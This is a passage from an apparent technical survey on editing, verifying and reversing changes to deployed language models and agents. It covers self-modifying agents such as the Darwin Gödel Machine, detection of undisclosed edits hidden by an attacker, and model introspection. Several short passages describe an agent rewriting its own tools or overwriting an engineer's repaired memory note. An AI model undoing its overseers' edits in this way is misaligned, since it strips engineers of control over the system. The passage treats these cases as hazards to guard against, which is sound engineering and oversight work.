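For instance, if "9090" leads "8080" by 3 points, the operator can leave any set of layers whose total is below 1.5. If the lead is narrow, the total must be much lower.

Calculating $T$ requires the full recomputation the operator wants to avoid, so CacheReforge uses earlier trials to estimate the risk. It records which version of the adapter produced each layer's entries and multiplies how far the adapter has moved since then by that layer's measured sensitivity. It then recomputes from the first affected layer to the last layer whose estimate is above a threshold. On two Qwen2.5 models, this reduced the divergence from a fresh cache by 92.4 per cent compared with using the old cache. It recomputed 5.44 per cent of the layers on average and took 93.2 per cent less time than reading the whole text again. The operator has to measure the sensitivities again for each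 model, adapter configuration and type of work, and the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the estimate.

### Replacing the harness

Harness code is ordinary software, so the older tools apply to it directly. In *Kitsune*, Hayden, Saur and colleagues (2014) replaced whole C programs while they ran, using conversions that programmers wrote, and found essentially no loss of speed across six widely used programs. Some agents also change their own harness. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent replaces its own functions in memory as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

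The Darwin Gödel Machine makes its changes between runs. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, substituted tests. They started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model inside it stayed frozen throughout. Each round had four stages:

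1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scores and agents with few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it does well enough.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds of search, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. It had gained finer editing tools, and it now made several attempts and chose the best. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had not used, the new harness scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original.

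Picking the best of many agents on a small test exaggerates the gain. In a second run, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent on 50 exercises from Aider Polyglot but 30.7 per cent on the full set. The original agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so most of the improvement was real.

Zhang and colleagues keep every version in the archive because a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. The lineage of the final SWE-bench agent includes two such changes. Such drops wouldn't be acceptable in a live service, where users would have to work with the weaker version. Testing between runs also avoids state conversion, because each new agent starts its tasks afresh. An agent that had to continue its predecessor's half-finished work would need a conversion, and these tests wouldn't detect faults in that conversion.

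### Several versions at once

Large services run many copies of a model (replicas) and commonly update a few at a time. During an update, a conversation that began on an old replica may continue on an updated one. The simplest precaution is to keep each conversation on the version where it started, or to recompute its cache when it moves. Cao and colleagues note that existing systems check whether a cache has the right text and belongs to the right adapter, but not which version of that adapter produced it. A shared cache therefore also needs a version label.

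Replicas that share a memory store can damage each other's records. Suppose a new replica adds a start date to the note about port 9090. An old replica, which has no place for dates, reads the note, corrects a spelling mistake and saves it without the date. Makris and Bazzi warn that converting data forwards and backwards between versions can lose information in this way. The service can avoid this by making the old version preserve fields it doesn't recognise, or by giving it read-only access to the store until the update is complete.

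An agent that can write to its own memory can also undo an engineer's edit, even when the software works correctly. Suppose an agent reads the note "port 8080" at the start of a long task, and an engineer changes the note to 9090 an hour later. The agent still has the old text in its context, so when it finishes, it may save a summary that changes the note back to 8080. The memory store can prevent this by giving each record a version number and rejecting any write based on an older version, so that the agent has to read the record again before changing it. This doesn't help if the agent saves the old port as a new record.

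The same can happen to harness code if an agent can rewrite a tool that an engineer has just repaired. File permissions can protect the repair, provided the agent can't change the permissions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code but not the program that selects parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

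## Checking what an edit changed

After editing an AI system to give 9090 as the test server's port, an engineer needs to check whether the edit is installed in the running system, whether it works, and whether it changed anything else. Each check needs different evidence. The system can have the intended weight file installed and still give the wrong port. An edit that produces the right port may also have changed the system's answer for the production server.

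### Confirming that the edit is installed

The usual check on a file is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. The engineer can publish the hash of the edited weights, and the operator can recompute it before loading them.

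Rivadeneira Quintero hashed the intermediate steps as well as the finished modules. Each patch had its own hash and a reference to the patch before it. Rivadeneira Quintero also hashed the program file that loads and runs the added components. In the later stage of the study, this file was identical for all tasks and both host model families. The modules therefore differed only in their weights, and no session had hidden a task-specific program in the loading code.

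A hash describes a file on disk, but the service may have loaded a different file. Remote attestation reduces this uncertainty. A processor with a built-in secret key measures the software as it starts and signs the result, and a remote user compares that result with the expected one. The user still has to trust the processor's maker. The measurement must also include the harness and any adapters, because either can change the system's answers even if the base weights stay the same.

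Neither check tests how the system behaves. Identical weights can give different answers on different processors, as some of the agent-written multiplication modules did. A hash can confirm that a note about port 9090 is in the memory store, but the harness may never load the note into the model's context.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) defines three properties for testing a change. A repair has efficacy if the repaired network is right on every input in the set that the original got wrong, and it generalises if the network is also right on similar inputs. It has locality if the repaired network behaves like the original on dissimilar inputs.

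| Property | Test prompt | Answer after a good edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The test server listens on port" | 9090 |
| Generalisation | "Which port do I use to reach the test server?" | 9090 |
| Locality | "The production server listens on port" | 8080, as before |

Someone has to decide which inputs count as similar. Benchmarks usually have separate tests for ripple effects, such as a change in the test server's full address.

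The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. CounterFact requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to change the answer from 8080 to 9090, and the edited model gives 9090 a probability of 2 per cent, 8080 a probability of 1 per cent and 443 a probability of 60 per cent. The edit counts as a success, although the model would most likely write 443.

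CounterFact studies often combine the scores for edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects in a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest score. When Youssef and colleagues put the plain statement in Llama 3 8B's prompt, the scores were 100, 89.4 and 49.4 per cent, which give a harmonic mean of 72.4 and an ordinary average of 79.6. Neither figure shows which score is low, so it is better to report all three separately.

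### When the test supplies the answer

Many published success rates for factual edits come from tests that give the model part of the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions taken from three question-answering datasets. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they took the questions the model got wrong, edited in the right answer to one question at a time, and asked that question again.

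The edits succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time on average under the usual test, but only 38.9 per cent of the time when the models had to answer as they would for a user (38.5 per cent for Llama 2 7B). The same change of test lowered the average on CounterFact from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent, so most of the fall came from the test rather than harder questions.

The usual test relies on teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens instead of its own. Suppose the tokenizer splits 9090 into four digits, and the edited model still begins its answer with 8. The test marks that digit wrong, then supplies the correct 9 before the model predicts the next digit. The model can now predict 0 correctly, although it would not have produced "90" without the supplied 9.

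The test also scores each token separately, so the old answer, 8080, would get 50 per cent for matching the correct answer, 9090, in two of four places. It ignores everything beyond the length of the correct answer, so a model that wrote "9090, but use 8080" would get full marks.

Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time in an experiment on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. They also added a task instruction before the question, so that the test prompt no longer matched the one used for the edit. Each column in the table includes the changes from the columns to its left. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory module. All figures are percentages.

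| Method | Usual test | With a task instruction | Model's own earlier tokens | Whole answer must be right | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing inflated every method's score, but cutting off the answer inflated the scores of four of the five methods even more. ROME's score fell 7.9 points when the edited model had to continue from its own tokens and 22.7 points when it had to stop by itself. GRACE lost most of its score when the prompt included an instruction. This fits its design, since extra text can move the activation outside the radius of the stored key.

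Some of the lost points reflect poor formatting more than missing knowledge. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name, though a user could still get the answer. Another model gave the right date for April Fools' Day but added that it ended at noon on 2 April, which would mislead a user. The final column counts both answers as failures, so it understates how often the new fact is present but is closer to what a user would experience.

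Edits did much worse when 1,000 were made one after another, with an average success rate of 9.3 per cent under realistic testing across the methods and models. ROME and MEMIT were at or below 0.2 per cent on all three models, while FT-M averaged 40.5 per cent. AlphaEdit was not among the methods tested, so these results don't show how it would do.

GRACE had a perfect locality score after those 1,000 edits, but a success rate of only 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. An edit that does nothing also has perfect locality, so the score means little on its own. FT-M kept more of its edits, 22.9 per cent on Llama 3 8B, but the model then answered only 0.4 per cent of unrelated questions correctly.

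### Failures too rare to sample

Even a test with realistic prompts can miss failures, because it covers only some of the possible inputs. For example, the agent-written addition circuits passed their sealed test, but they can fail when five to eight columns in a row each sum to 9.

Two random digits sum to 9 with probability $p = 0.1$. In a 30-digit addition, a run of at least five such columns can begin at the first column, or at any of the next 25 if the column before it does not sum to 9. The probability of such a run is therefore about

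$$p^5 + 25(1-p)p^5 = 0.000235$$

or 0.0235 per cent. The probability that 100 random additions include at least one is

$$1-(1-0.000235)^{100} \approx 0.023$$

A test with 100 additions of this length would therefore miss the problem about 98 times in 100. The sealed test had 3,000 additions per circuit, 100 at each length from 1 to 30 digits, but most were too short to be likely to contain a long run. The whole test had about a 27 per cent chance of including a run of five. A run causes an error only if a carry enters it, so the chance of seeing an error was lower still.

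A tester would need about 12,750 random 30-digit additions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such run. If the circuit fails only on runs of eight, which appear about once in 4.8 million additions, random testing is close to useless. As a rough rule, when $n$ random tests all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For 100 tests, that limit is 3 per cent, more than a hundred times the failure rate in the first case.

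A tester who knows how the circuit works can do much better by writing 30 additions, each with a carry entering a run of 9s one column longer than the last, and finding the length at which the circuit fails. She can also test every case for a single column, since there are only 200 (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry). But those tests would miss the fault, which appears only when many columns act together.

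Directed tests like these are harder to write for a fact, because nobody can list every way of asking about the test server, and the model's other knowledge can affect the answer to each differently.

### Repairs with a proof

For some networks, engineers can prove that a repair works on every input in a stated set, instead of testing only a sample. Such a repair can be hard to find because a weight before a ReLU unit affects both how fast the unit's output rises and when it switches on. For example, with $w=1$, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(ws-9)$ switches on when $s$ is above 9. Changing $w$ to 2 makes the output rise twice as fast, but the unit also switches on earlier, when $s$ is above 4.5. In a large network, one change can switch many units on or off, so finding the right set of changes becomes extremely hard.

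Sotoudeh and Thakur use one copy of the network to determine which units are on and another to compute the values. The first keeps its original weights, and the engineer changes weights only in the second. For any fixed input, the output then depends linearly on the changes to any single layer.

A small network in their paper returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair has to bring the first output between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are changes to three numbers in one layer, the new outputs are

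$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5a$$

$$N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c$$

These equations and limits form a linear program, which standard software can solve. The smallest total change is $a = 0.6$, $b \approx 1.13$ and $c = 0$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. If no solution exists, the software will prove it, whereas an engineer whose fine-tuning has failed can't tell whether different settings would have worked.

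The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. If the outputs at a region's corners satisfy a linear requirement, the outputs at all points between them do too. The program therefore needs to check only the corners.

The largest experiment used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, which initially classified 18.6 per cent of 752 difficult photographs correctly. The algorithm could make it classify all 752 correctly by changing any one of seven layers. It proved that no such repair was possible in two other layers, and it ran out of time on one more. The best repair took about eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the difficult photographs lowered it by at least 13.4 points.

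The guarantee covers only the inputs that the repair targets. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, with 13,350 weights, on ten flat slices of its five-dimensional input space. The proof holds for every point on those slices. Of 5,466 other inputs on which the original network had broken the same safety rule, the repaired network handled 5,176 correctly and failed on 290. It made no errors on 5,466 inputs that the original had handled correctly, but that result comes from testing rather than proof.

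Fine-tuning can also generalise better than a proven repair. In an experiment on handwritten digits blurred by fog, one fine-tuning set-up raised accuracy on new foggy images by 60.0 points, while the better of two proven repairs raised it by 46.0. Fine-tuning did far worse with different settings, so an engineer could not count on the better result.

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) removed the need to list regions and corners. Its method, PREPARED, calculates upper and lower limits on the output while the weights are still unknown. Suppose an input $x$ can be anywhere from 1 to 2 and the layer multiplies it by an unknown weight $w$. An upper limit $v$ on the product must satisfy $v \ge w$ and $v \ge 2w$. Both conditions are linear in $w$, so a linear program can choose the weight and guarantee the limit at the same time.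 In later layers, this would involve multiplying two unknowns, so the method keeps the weights there fixed and adjusts only the biases.

Within a ten-minute limit, PREPARED solved all 423 problems that required a network from a verification competition to satisfy one property, while the two alternatives solved 185 and 117. PREPARED also solved 62 of 66 problems that required a network to satisfy all its properties at once. The output bounds it calculates can be wider than the true range, so it may miss an edit that exists, but any edit it finds comes with a valid proof.

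PREPARED can handle larger networks by changing only the last few layers. Tao and Thakur used this approach to edit BERT, an early language model, for classifying the sentiment of sentences. The method guarantees that the classification stays the same for every input within a small numerical distance of the original. That region is unlikely to include every paraphrase of a sentence, because a paraphrase may use different words in a different order.

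In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the same two researchers, Tao and Thakur, applied a related method to much newer language models, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. This time the proof covers the model's gradients at the listed inputs. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to each part of an input. In one example, a small Llama model had classified a positive sentence as negative. After they edited the model to make its sensitivity to each word close to that of a larger model, it classified the sentence correctly.

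| Work | What the proof guarantees | For which inputs | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | The required output | Listed points, lines or flat slices | 13,350 to 727,626 weights |
| Tao and Thakur, 2024 | An output within stated limits | Every input in a defined region | Competition networks, image classifiers, BERT |
| Tao and Thakur, 2025 | Gradients within stated limits | Listed inputs | Image classifiers, Llama 3, Qwen 3 |

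None of these proofs could show that a chat model will give port 9090 however a user asks, because that would require a mathematical description of every relevant question, and no such description exists. Compiled arithmetic is easier because its inputs are simple to define. For example, Sah proved that a calculator circuit keeps its error small enough in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Measuring side effects in the output

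To look for unintended changes, engineers can run the original and edited models on the same text and compare their predictions. For each position, the KL divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the edited ones $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $i$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero only if every probability is the same, so it can reveal changes too small to alter the chosen token.

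An average over many positions can still be small when an edit has made a serious change. Suppose the original model gives 8080 a probability of 99 per cent as the production server's port and 9090 a probability of 1 per cent, and the edit reverses them. The divergence at that position is about 4.5, but if nothing else changes in a sample of 10,000 positions, the average is 0.00045. In Rivadeneira Quintero's study, running the unmodified Qwen model at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision produced a larger average, 0.00078.

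In the same study, the four modules that failed the side-effect test would all have passed on average divergence alone, because none exceeded 0.00042 and the limit was 0.01. Engineers should therefore also count changed top predictions and look at the largest individual differences. They should also run both models at the same precision and on the same hardware, so that numerical noise doesn't look like an effect of the edit.

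The choice of text matters just as much. Wikipedia articles rarely mention a company's test server, so an edit could corrupt every other port number without visibly changing the results on those articles. Questions about the production server, other ports and other facts about the test server are much more likely to expose the problem. For a gated circuit, the most useful texts resemble its trigger but aren't genuine requests.

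When a model contains several edits, testing the removal of one can require two standards of comparison. In their work on reversing edits, Jiang and colleagues compare answers about the removed fact with those of the original model, and answers about the remaining edits with those of the edited model before the removal.

### Comparing the internals

If engineers have both sets of weights, they can also compare the models internally, which researchers call model diffing. The simplest version subtracts one set of weights from the other. After a ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, while ordinary fine-tuning may change every matrix.

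The weight difference from a ROME edit can also help identify the edited subject, because the edit has its strongest effect on keys like that subject's. An auditor could run a list of names through the model, multiply each name's key by the weight difference, and see which name produces an unusually strong response. "The test server" should produce one, although names with similar keys would too. The method works only if the auditor has the original weights and the subject is on the list.

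The difference in weights is harder to interpret when training has changed millions of them. Engineers can then run the same text through both models and subtract the activations at each layer:

$$\delta_\ell(x) = h'_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x)$$

Here $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ are the residual streams of the original and edited models after layer $\ell$. The first layer with a non-zero difference is where the edit first takes effect on that input. A large difference in a later layer may just result from a small one in an earlier layer.

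In 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that these differences can reveal what a model was trained on. They took models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject and measured the average difference over the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added that difference to the model's activations as a steering vector, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data made the trace much weaker, so finding no trace does not prove that nobody has trained the model on something specific.

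This approach would probably work less well for a single ROME edit. Narrow fine-tuning pushed the models towards their subject even on unrelated text, while a ROME edit adds almost nothing unless the input resembles its key. An auditor looking for such an edit would do better to inspect the weights or ask the model about likely subjects.

### Detecting undisclosed edits

Someone who downloads a model from a public website may have no original to compare it with. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and co-authors tested whether edits can be detected from the edited model alone. In this task, which they call DEED (detecting knowledge edits), a classifier has to decide whether a fact the model states came from training or from an edit.

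The researchers applied up to 1,000 edits with each of four methods to two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and kept the successful ones. For each fact, they gave the model a paraphrased prompt and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained a simple classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table shows its F1 score on other facts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). MEND and MALMEN use a second network to calculate the weight changes.

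| Editing method | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| No edit, as a control | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

ROME edits are easy to detect because they give the edited facts unusually high probabilities. MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, which makes edited and unedited facts harder to separate. Giving the classifier activations as well as probabilities did not always help. For MEND edits in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, adding them lowered its score from 73.0 to 53.6.

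The auditor doesn't need examples of edits from the suspect model. Youssef and co-authors trained the classifier on edits they made in the base model, then applied it to an instruction-tuned version. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the F1 score was 95, close to its 96.6 on the base model. The classifier transferred less reliably when the kind of fact also changed. After training on MALMEN edits from ZsRE, it scored only 25.9 on CounterFact edits in GPT-J and 6.8 in GPT-2 XL. In every test, the training edits and the test edits were made with the same method, but a real auditor may not know which method an attacker used.

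Even the best result would produce many false alarms in practice. With ROME edits in GPT-J, the classifier had a precision of 98.6 per cent and a recall of 97.4 per cent. If half the test facts were edited, as the control scores suggest, it wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of unedited facts. If an attacker hid 10 edits among 10,000 facts, the classifier would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 138 unedited facts. It would still be useful, since a person can check 148 facts more easily than 10,000.

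Jiang and colleagues describe two later developments. KETI, which Xiaopeng Li and co-authors published in 2025, sorts edits into several types instead of only separating edited facts from unedited ones. In 2026, Youssef and co-authors found a way to identify the edited weights by running random inputs through the model, and to recover the edited relation and the new answer. This could help an auditor who has no list of suspicious facts, and a repair could then target those weights.

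### Asking the model

An engineer could also ask the model whether anyone has changed it. The closest experiments changed activations, not weights. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's residual stream and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. In control trials, he asked the same question without adding anything.

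Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when the vector was injected at the most effective layer and strength. False alarms were very rare in the models Anthropic had released. The model did not detect a vector that was too weak, and its answers became confused when the vector was too strong.

A report of an injected concept was therefore worth investigating, but the model missed about four in five injections even under the best conditions. An edited fact is probably harder to notice. An injected vector disturbs the computation while the model is answering the question, but an edit to the test server's port has almost no effect until someone mentions the server. When someone does, the model retrieves 9090 much as it would a fact it learned in training.

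## Undoing an edit

How completely engineers can undo an edit depends mostly on what they saved before making it. With a full copy of the old system, they can restore every number. If they have only the edited model, they can at best estimate how the old one behaved.

### Restoring a snapshot

Restoring a snapshot is the cleanest way to undo an edit. The engineer loads the old weight file and checks its hash against the one on record. If they match, every weight has its old value again. The main drawback is the storage space snapshots need. GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion weights take up about 3 GB at 16 bits each, and the largest open models take up hundreds of gigabytes.

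Engineers can save much less if they know which weights an edit will change. ROME rewrites a single matrix, which has about 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL, so a copy takes about 20 MB. The *WeightCode* edit that taught a small network to use the command "jump" changed 257 weights, and a list of their positions and old values would be enough to reverse it.

A snapshot has to include whatever the edit changed. Anthropic, for example, needed the old settings, code and system prompt to undo its three changes to Claude Code, and a copy of the weights would not have helped. The parts of the restored system also have to work together. If the memory store has moved to a new format since the snapshot, the old harness may not be able to read it until someone converts the records back.

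Restoring a snapshot from before a bad edit also removes every later change. If engineers made a bad edit on Monday and three good ones by Friday, going back to the weights saved before Monday's edit removes all four. They then have to redo the three good ones, which is possible only if they kept a record of them.

### Detaching a separate part

An edit that adds new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged is nearly as easy to undo. If the host computes $Wx + B(Ax)$ and keeps the adapter's two matrices in their own file, the operator can undo the edit by no longer loading that file, because $W$ never changed. An engineer can also undo the edits in Rivadeneira Quintero's study by deleting the added heads and neurons from the exported model. The one exception among the 55 official sessions also made a small change to an attention matrix in the first layer, which would remain after the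 new components were deleted.

GRACE stores each edit as a row in a table, and deleting the row restores the original computation for that input. But when GRACE adds a conflicting row near an existing one, it shrinks the existing row's radius, and deleting the newer row doesn't reverse this. The older correction would still cover fewer phrasings than it did before the conflict.

The operator also has to recompute the attention cache of any conversation already under way, or the removed edit can go on affecting the answers.

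### Subtracting a merged edit

Operators often merge an adapter into the host's weights. If they then discard the original weights and keep only the adapter, the obvious way back is to subtract it:

$$(W + BA) - BA = W$$

Subtracting an adapter that was added to a model's weights restores the original weights in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each result to the nearest number its format can represent. In bfloat16, those numbers are 0.0078125 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.00390625 apart between 0.5 and 1. Suppose one weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078125, so the computer stores 1.0 and the addition has no effect. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375. The weight is now off by about 0.0039, more than the 0.003 the adapter was supposed to add.

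Subtracting the adapter's update at 32-bit precision doesn't restore the original weights if the merged file is in bfloat16. If the merge adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.0, bfloat16 rounds the sum back to 1.0, and subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997. The errors are smaller for small weights, since bfloat16 values near 0.01 are only about 0.00006 apart. The model may behave almost as it did before, but its hash won't match the original's. An operator who expects to remove an adapter should keep the unmerged weights.

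### When a later edit depends on an earlier one

Subtraction can also damage other edits, even without rounding, because most editors calculate each change from the weights as they find them. Take the two-dimensional ROME example again, where the matrix and the covariance both start as the identity. Edit A makes the key $(1, 0)$ return $(1, 1)$. Through interference, the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ now returns $(0.6, 1.4)$. Edit B should make this second key return $(0.6, 2.4)$, so ROME has to supply only the missing 1.0. The two changes are

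$$\Delta_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \Delta_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

With both edits in place, the second key returns $(0.6, 2.4)$, as intended. If the engineer then subtracts $\Delta_A$, the second key returns $(0.6, 1.8)$, because the missing 0.6 was a side effect of edit A and was never part of $\Delta_B$.

Some editing methods create this dependence deliberately. Jiang and colleagues describe SimIE, an extension of ROME that uses information from earlier edits to adjust each new one, so that a long series does less damage.

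To remove edit A properly, the engineer has to restore the weights from before A and rerun the editor for B. The editor then supplies 1.6 instead of 1.0, and the second key returns $(0.6, 2.4)$. Adding the stored $\Delta_B$ to the old weights would again give 1.8 instead of 2.4. A log of edits should therefore keep the request or program behind each edit as well as the weight change it made.

Rivadeneira Quintero's chain of hashed patches, each linked to its parent, is a log like this. Each patch is a Python script that builds the new components, and the system also saved the values it wrote. After measuring a new version of the model, the agent could keep the patch or revert it. An engineer can use the parent links to see which patches came after the one to be removed, but not which of those depend on it, so she still has to rerun or retest them.

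### Recovery without the original model

Someone who downloads an edited model may have neither the original weights nor a log of the edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to undo edits using only the edited weights. A ROME edit usually has to write the new answer into a weight matrix very strongly for the model to choose it, so the edit should stand out when the matrix is split into parts ranked by size.

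The tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

Each term is a column multiplied by a row, like a ROME update. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the sizes of the terms, from largest to smallest. The method deletes the first $k$ terms.

Suppose the original matrix is the 2×2 identity and an edit adds 9 to its top-left entry. The edited matrix then has two terms, of sizes 10 and 1. Deleting the larger term removes the 9 that the edit added, but also the original 1. A real matrix has a thousand or more terms, and deleting a few often does little harm.

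In GPT-2 XL, the largest term of the edited matrix was almost the same as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the largest terms. Youssef and colleagues tested 310 ROME edits, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model returned to its original next token and the percentage on which it still gave the edited one.

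| Model | Original answer, 1 term deleted | Edited answer, 1 term deleted | Original answer, 15 terms deleted | Edited answer, 15 terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 7.4 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 60.7 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 95.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

Removing the new answer was easier than recovering the old one. With 15 terms deleted, GPT-J gave neither the new answer nor the old one about 19 per cent of the time. Some such answers are harmless, such as "footballer" instead of "soccer player" for David Beckham, but others are new errors. The unedited Llama 3 completed a sentence about Doug Paisley's citizenship with "Canada". The edit changed this to "Belgium", and the reversal changed it to "the United States".

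Deleting 15 terms did no visible harm to Llama 3 on six general language tests. Edits made with other methods take far larger deletions to undo. AlphaEdit keeps its changes away from the directions used for ordinary facts, so its edits don't stand out among the largest terms. Recovering 64 per cent of the original answers, the best result for Llama 3, required deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 terms in each edited matrix, and the general tests did not cover a deletion that large. Choosing the best number of terms is also a problem in practice, because it requires comparing the results with the original model's answers, which the engineer doesn't have.

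### Removing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest terms can't separate a harmful edit from a useful one. In the small example, a second edit that adds 8 to the bottom-right entry would leave the matrix with terms of sizes 10 and 9. Those sizes don't indicate which edit the owner wants to keep. In real models, a single term can also contain parts of several edits.

Jiang and colleagues measured this loss in a preprint of September 2026. They made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, then deleted the 256 largest terms of the edited matrix. On paraphrased prompts about the edits they wanted to keep, the resulting model agreed with the edited model only 21 per cent of the time. The original model agreed with the edited model just as often, so almost nothing remained of those edits.

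Their alternative reverses only selected edits. The engineer needs the edited model and a list of the facts to reverse, with a paraphrased question for each. She doesn't need the original model or any information about the other edits. The method has five steps:

1. **Split the matrix.** Singular value decomposition separates the edited matrix into a dominant part, $W_{\text{dom}}$, and a remainder, $W_{\text{res}}$. The dominant part has the 256 largest terms in GPT-2 XL and the 512 largest in the other models.
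2. **Add gates.** Each number in the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ of the dominant part gets its own multiplier between 0 and 1. Reducing a multiplier weakens one entry of a term without deleting the whole term.
3. **Restore the lengths.** The software rescales each gated vector to its original length. All gates start at 0.9, so this rescaling cancels them at first, and the process begins with the edited model exactly as it was.
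4. **Train the gates.** The target is a reference model without the dominant part, as a rough substitute for the original. Gradient descent adjusts only the gates, for 500 rounds when reversing 50 facts.
5. **Rebuild the matrix.** The new matrix is $W_{\text{res}} + W'_{\text{dom}}$, where $W'_{\text{dom}}$ is the gated version of the dominant part. If the edits changed several layers, the method works from the highest layer down.

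Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{ref}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{rev}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{int}}\, \big\lVert (W_{\text{dom}} - W'_{\text{dom}})\,k \big\rVert^2$$

averaged over the selected facts. The first part moves the reversed model's prediction for the next token, $P_{\text{rev}}$, towards the reference model's, $P_{\text{ref}}$. The second penalises any effect on the keys $k$ at tokens other than the last one of the subject's name, which is where ROME stores its facts. During training, the method also adds a little random noise to the key at the subject, so that the result depends less on one phrasing.

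Both parts are necessary. Without the first, the gates had almost no effect. Without the second, agreement on the facts to be kept fell from 74 to 23 per cent in GPT-2 XL.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to write the reference model's answers back in as new edits. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL after 100 ROME edits, 50 of which were reversed together. "Kept" is the percentage of kept facts on which the model matches the edited version, and "reversed" is the percentage of reversed facts on which it matches the original.

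| Method | CounterFact, kept | CounterFact, reversed | ZsRE, kept | ZsRE, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 100 | 21 | 100 | 6 |
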